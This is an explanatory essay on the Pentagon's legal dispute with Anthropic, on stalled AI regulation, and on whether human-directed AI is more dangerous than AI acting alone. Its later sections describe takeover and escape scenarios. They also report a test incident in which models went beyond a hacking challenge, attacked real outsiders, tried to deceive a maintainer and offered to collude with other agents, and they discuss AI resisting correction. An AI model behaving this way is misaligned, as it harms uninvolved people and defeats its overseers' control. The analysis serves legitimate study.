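On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to accept. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries.

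The limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, though it does train each new version. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memo in which Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a secret military operation. Michael wrote that this episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

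Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the government had used two laws.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A narrower procurement law | A broader supply-chain law from 2018 |
| Does the label fit? | No | Yes, and the supplier needs no bad motive |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
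| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation by 2 votes to 1 |

The courts' readings of the two laws are compatible, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted, which decides whether it violated Anthropic's freedom of speech.

The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing financial harm to one company against judicial management of military technology "during an active military conflict". Courts are often least willing to overrule a government in wartime, when armed forces are also most likely to loosen their own restraints.

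On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, so the designation under the 2018 law stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

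### Who should decide?

The case for the government is that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how a country fights. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for a think tank that filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A supplier that can change or withdraw its product creates a risk even if it means no harm.

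Anthropic agrees that the military should run its own operations. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says the company's two exceptions concern broad kinds of use, not particular decisions in the field. The company also argues that "lawful" is a weak limit because AI enables forms of surveillance that lawmakers didn't have in mind when they wrote existing laws.

Seventeen former national security officials supported the request for a rehearing, as Vincent (2026) reported for the news site DefenseScoop. They say the Pentagon hasn't explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance.

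Both sides have a good point, but about different decisions. Nobody elected Anthropic, and people who like its two limits might dislike another company's. But a supplier that turns down a contract doesn't stop the government from buying elsewhere, and the California court said the Pentagon was free to do so. The government's best reply is that contractors had built Claude into their own products, so switching suppliers wouldn't have removed it from the military's systems. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought the 2018 law was never meant for a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Congress could settle which uses are allowed and what a supplier may refuse, and whatever it decided would have more democratic authority than the result of a contract negotiation.

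Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from using AI. Michael said that about 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals were calling small rivals by April. Michael called relying on one model a mistake and now wants several.

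One supplier's refusal has less effect when there are more suppliers. If the Pentagon has four, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing a certain use, all four will refuse only about 6 percent of the time. In practice the chance may be even lower, because the other suppliers have seen what refusing can cost. Anthropic told the court it might lose hundreds of millions of dollars in contracts, or even billions. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but OpenAI's models were among those that replaced Anthropic's.

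The ruling could also affect AI systems that themselves refuse orders. The appeals court held that the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law can cover a company shaping its model's behaviour in training, even with noble intentions. A government could try to use the same reasoning against a developer that trained its AI to refuse illegal orders, including orders to help with a coup.

### From public worry to binding rules

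*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), from the polling centre AP-NORC, reported that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Some people who build AI are also worried. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

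Congress hasn't turned any of this into a binding rule. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
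| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some harms |

Refusal also protects the status quo, because a change often needs several approvals. A bill usually has to get through a committee and a full vote in each chamber of Congress, and then the president has to sign it. If each of these five steps has a 60 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the bill becomes law only about 8 percent of the time. The steps aren't really independent, since a popular bill does better at all of them, but opponents can still stop a bill at any one step.

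People who worry about AI may still vote on other issues. Suppose 64 voters out of 100 think AI is moving too fast, but 60 of them choose a candidate because of prices, immigration or health care. A politician who ignores AI then risks losing only four votes, and may gain the support of the AI industry, for which AI policy is the main issue.

The 64 who said "too fast" may also disagree about what to do. Some might want a pause, others safety tests, and others protection for their jobs, and there may be no majority for any of these plans. Politicians whose voters dislike the other party may also be reluctant to help it pass a popular law, even one those voters want.

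If one country holds back, others can take its place, much as other suppliers replaced Anthropic. This probably helps explain why the employees asked for an international effort and not just an American law. Their letter was only a request. If 1,100 skilled people stopped work together, companies would struggle to replace them today, but that may get easier as AI takes over more of the research.

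Widespread concern sometimes becomes law after a disaster. Bills to tighten American food and drug rules had been stalled in Congress since 1933. In 1937, a badly made medicine killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress passed a law that tightened the rules and also required companies to test new drugs for safety before selling them. An existing bill could likewise pass quickly after an AI disaster, although most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

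## Whether AI directed by people is more dangerous than AI acting alone

People can stop an AI by refusing to help it only if it needs their help. A sufficiently capable AI acting alone might not need anyone, and an AI directed by people already has at least one willing helper. There are reasons to fear both, and it isn't obvious which is more dangerous.

### The claim

The claim is that AI serving people with unstable or conflicting values may cause more expected harm than equally capable AI acting alone. Expected harm is how bad an outcome would be, multiplied by how likely it is. Holding capability equal rules out unfair comparisons, such as one between a superpower's military AI and a rogue program on a laptop.

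Ordinary harm also differs from irreversible loss. A fraud that costs $1 million a day does more damage in a year than a single theft of $300 million, but people can recover from either, unlike extinction or a permanent dictatorship. AI directed by people could cause irreversible loss too. Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* gives the example of a group of people who use AI to seize power from everyone else.

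### Why people could make AI more dangerous

The case for the claim has four premises:

1. People supply hostile aims, access and legitimacy.
2. Rivalry rewards haste.
3. Obedient AI removes friction.
4. Cruelty can be worse than indifference.

Many people already want to rob, conquer or take revenge, and radio showed how far a new technology can spread existing hostility. An AI acting alone would have to acquire a harmful goal by accident, then find money, machines and people who trusted it. A president has all three on the first day in office. If a president orders the police to track opposition politicians through street cameras, many officers will assume the order is legal, whereas an AI acting alone would have to break into the cameras.

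Rivalry makes people careless even when they mean no harm. A company that spends six months testing a model may lose its customers to a competitor that skips this testing, and a general who waits for a safer weapon may face an enemy already armed with a less safe one.

Obedient AI then removes many of the people who might have refused to help.

### Cruelty and indifference

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. It argues, among other things, that people are more likely than AI to do evil out of sadism or revenge. Evolution sometimes favored cruelty because it often helped our ancestors, whereas AI developers try not to reward it. A ruler whom Anna had once humiliated might make her suffer even after taking her land, while an AI that wanted the land for a power station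 would have no reason to.

Forethought also gives a reason to expect less cruelty from a ruler who has total control and enormous wealth. Many rulers hurt people to stay in power, and such a ruler would have less need to, though this reasoning doesn't apply to rulers who enjoy cruelty.

Indifference can cause suffering too. People raise and kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, many of them in terrible conditions, though few of the people involved hate the animals. An indifferent AI might treat people similarly if it had some use for them. It might also threaten to hurt people simply because threats work.

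Suppose that in one future a sadistic ruler tortures one person in a thousand and leaves everyone else alone, and in another an indifferent AI kills everybody quickly. The ruler would torture about 8 million people, and about 8 billion would go on living. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering would prefer the AI. Most people would probably prefer the ruler, though perhaps not if the ruler tortured half the population. So cruelty can be worse than extinction, depending on how many people suffer, how badly, and how much the other lives count.

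### Who would seize power?

Forethought thinks today's AI systems are much nicer, more patient and more honest than people. Developers repeatedly reward them for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely than a parent can a child. But comparing the average AI with the average person doesn't show which is more dangerous, because most AIs and most people wouldn't try to take over the world.

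This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate Forethought's argument. Suppose everyone's values had a score, higher for better values, and the scores followed a bell curve. Suppose also that anyone who scored below −2 would seize power given the chance.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Average among those below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 1 | 2 | −2.9 |
| People, if they vary half as much as AI | 0 | 1 | −2.4 |
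| People, if they vary as much as AI | 0 | 2 | −3.1 |

The average AI is better than the average person in every case, but if people vary only half as much as AIs do, the AIs that would seize power are worse than the people who would. Forethought expects AI to vary more because we know roughly what people are like and much less about future AI systems. It also says that people vary massively in how moral they are, and that those who seize power may be unusually self-obsessed and callous.

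Forethought then criticises its own account, arguing that whether someone seizes power may depend less on their goals than on their willingness to break rules. An AI might take over because it thought it could run the world's hospitals better, and it might be right. In that case its developers would have given it decent goals but failed to make it obedient.

Overall, Forethought leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though it calls the essay a rough note. It also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid stupid and harmful mistakes, but concedes that a person following AI advice could avoid them just as well.

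The argument is weakest where it generalises from today's polite assistants to future systems. Forethought itself warns that AI may learn mostly from tasks a computer can score, such as writing software. Such training rewards steady progress and efficient use of resources but does little to reward kindness. An AI with those drives might fill the future with well-organised activity that is worth almost nothing to people.

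Others disagree with Forethought. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter says various people on the forum had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover is probably better on average. The commenter also points out that the title has only "might", though many readers seemed to take it as "will".

### Why people could make AI safer

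Most people care about friends, love, games and happiness. Even a selfish ruler would probably want some of these for a small circle, so some of what makes life good would survive. An AI acting alone may share none of our values, and if value is fragile, even one that shared most of them might create a future worth very little. Forethought doubts that AI will have such alien goals, because AI systems learn much the same concepts as people do, but an AI can understand a concept such as friendship without caring about it.

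People with bad aims also have opponents, such as the banks that thieves try to rob or the neighbours of an aggressive country, and these opponents will have AI too. This protection is weaker against a small group that gets far ahead of everyone else.

Human rule is also easier to reverse, because people change their minds, lose elections and eventually die. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. An AI acting alone wouldn't grow old, and it might copy itself to guard against accidents. But this advantage of human rule shrinks if rulers leave enforcement to machines. If Stalin's guards had been AI systems loyal to his last orders, his successors might have been unable to free the prisoners.

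### An illustrative calculation

One way to combine these arguments is:

expected harm = probability of a bad aim × probability that nobody stops it × severity

The numbers below are illustrative. Severity is on a scale where 100 means that everyone dies.

| | Bad aim | Not stopped | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone AI | 0.05 | 0.4 | 100 | 2 |
| Human-directed AI | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 1.8 |
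| Human-directed AI, weaker safeguards | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30 | 4.5 |

People are more likely than a standalone AI to have a bad aim, but others are more likely to stop them, and the resulting harm is less severe on average. With these numbers, standalone AI is slightly worse. But human-directed AI becomes worse if the chance of not stopping a harmful person rises only slightly, from 0.2 to above about 0.22. If it rises to 0.5, human-directed AI is more than twice as bad.

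This calculation is more useful for showing which facts matter than for settling the question, because nobody knows the real numbers well enough. For example, a standalone AI's expected harm would be 0.4 if the probability that it has a bad aim were 0.01, but 8 if that probability were 0.2.

It also shows why people who agree on the facts may disagree about which danger is greater. In the first two rows, a standalone AI causes an irreversible catastrophe 2 percent of the time. People using AI cause harm that nobody stops 6 percent of the time, but most of it might be theft, repression or war from which others recover. If one in twenty of these cases is irreversible, the chance of irreversible loss is 0.3 percent. Someone who cares only about irreversible loss should worry nearly seven times as much about standalone AI, even though the expected harms are almost equal. With weaker safeguards,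 the chance from human-directed AI rises to 0.75 percent, still less than half the chance from standalone AI.

Cruelty could change the result again, because a world of permanent torture might be worse than extinction. Suppose one in a hundred unstopped human cases had a severity of 1,000 and the rest stayed at 30. The expected harm from human-directed AI would rise from 1.8 to about 2.4, exceeding that of standalone AI, so the comparison would depend on a rare outcome that nobody can estimate.

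### A theft and a test

Two events in 2026 illustrate the difference between harm that people intend and harm that they don't.

On 29 October, hackers stole $6.3 billion within minutes from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). People chose the aim and the target, and AI played only a small part. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says the hackers used one of Binance's own AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers, and that no other step required an AI model.

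People reversed some of the harm. About $3 billion was frozen within days (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), and Binance promised to repay its customers in full. But a former FBI official said publicly that North Korea spends stolen money on weapons of mass destruction. If so, an ordinary crime may make an irreversible loss slightly more likely.

The other event happened in July, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI models on a hacking challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 attempts a model went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to attack a public software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused to accept the model's work, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

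Nobody had chosen these targets. Nine of the ten attempts involved Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. It had also set up some of the tasks wrongly, which made breaking the test's limits look like the only way to succeed. But the same behaviour occurred in some attempts with correct instructions.

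In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to examine whether the model's behaviour could be excused by a belief that everyone in the test was imaginary. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. AISI (2026) points out that such failures matter beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised.

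Such incidents seem rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found only four others of similar or worse severity, all of them in hacking tests. But the search flagged only 9.2 million of these for possible signs of internet access, so in most of the rest the model probably had no chance to harm an outsider.

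The two events don't show that people are the greater danger, even though people stole billions and the model did no lasting damage. AI hardly contributed to the theft, and AISI shut down its test within an hour of the first alarm. The test also wasn't purely a case of AI acting alone, because people gave the model its goal and it chose only the targets.

The test does suggest that the calculation above defines a bad aim too narrowly. A standalone AI could be dangerous even with an ordinary goal if it was willing to harm whoever stood in the way. Mythos 5 targeted outsiders in 21 percent of its attempts, under conditions chosen to reveal what it was capable of. The result is weak evidence of how often a future AI would do so in ordinary use, but it makes 0.05 seem no more reliable a guess than 0.2.

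AISI's tests also weaken the hope that AI systems will keep each other in check. AISI tested the agents separately and hadn't asked them to cooperate, but one left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind.

### When rivalry causes the accident

The two dangers will often be hard to separate, because people's conflicts can lead them to release a poorly aligned AI. Suppose two companies have each built a new model. Without testing, each model has a 10 percent chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. Six months of testing lowers that chance to 2 percent. The market is worth 100, and the companies split it if they release at the same time. If only one tests, it arrives late and gets 10, while its rival gets 90. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing.

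| | Chance of catastrophe | Expected gain for A | Expected gain for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 4% | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Only A tests | 12% | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Neither tests | 19% | 40.5 | 40.5 |

A and B each gain more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. So neither tests, and both do worse than if they had both tested, even though nobody involved is cruel or wants a catastrophe.

A model with goals of its own would cause the disaster, but most of the risk also depends on people failing to agree to test, so the danger doesn't come from AI alone. An agreement to test would have removed 79 percent of the risk, and perfect alignment would have removed all of it. Those shares add up to 179 percent because the risk that depends on both causes is counted twice. That part of the risk can't be divided between people and AI.

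Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a broader version of this point. In this model, AI causes several kinds of harm, including deliberate misuse, accidents and gradual changes such as unemployment. Because these harms interact, they do much more damage together than they would separately, and the total could be catastrophic. For example, a wave of AI-assisted attacks might frighten a government into handing its defences to a system it hadn't tested. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, so we can't use the model to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

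Either danger can also turn into the other. A dictator might use AI to seize power and then find that the AI no longer obeys. An AI with its own goals might take sides in a civil war, because people who hate each other will often accept help from anyone.

So the two risks can't be fully compared as if they were separate, but measures against them can still be compared by how much each would reduce the total risk. In the example of the two companies, an agreement to test cuts the chance of catastrophe from 19 percent to 4 percent. A technical advance that made every model half as likely to escape control, without any agreement, would cut it only to about 10 percent. If the rivalry were less intense or the technical advance bigger, the advance could reduce the risk more than the agreement.

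### Could better alignment make things worse?

If alignment means getting AI to do what its owner wants, improving it makes AI less likely to act on its own but gives harmful owners a better tool. Suppose better alignment cuts the probability that a standalone AI has a bad aim from 0.05 to 0.01, which reduces its expected harm from 2 to 0.4. If the chance of failing to stop harmful people rises from 0.2 to 0.3 because their AI is more reliable, the expected harm from human-directed AI rises from 1.8 to 2.7. The total still falls from 3.8 to 3.1, so better alignment is worth having. But if that chance rises above about 0.38, better alignment increases the total harm. At 0.5, for example, the total is 4.9. Adding the two harms ignores their interactions, but the direction of the trade-off is plausible.

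Leaving AI poorly aligned would be an unreliable way to stop dictators from using it. A dictator who knew that an AI army might disobey would have a good reason to keep human soldiers. But a dictator in a hurry might not know this, or might take the risk anyway, and everyone would then face a poorly aligned army with a dictator's weapons. Poor alignment would also undermine the AI systems that other people use to defend themselves.

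Instead of making AI obedient, developers could give it good values and let it act on them, so that it would refuse to help a tyrant and perhaps try to stop one. But if they got the values slightly wrong, the AI would be acting alone and convinced it was doing good. It would be hard to correct, because it might see its developers as people it needed to stop.

A safer compromise is an AI that refuses to take part in serious crimes but doesn't resist when people correct it or switch it off. If its values were wrong, it would refuse some things it should have done, which is annoying but usually fixable. Such an AI would also let some crimes happen that it could have prevented. That would do real harm, but probably less than letting an AI overrule people based on values that nobody yet knows how to check.
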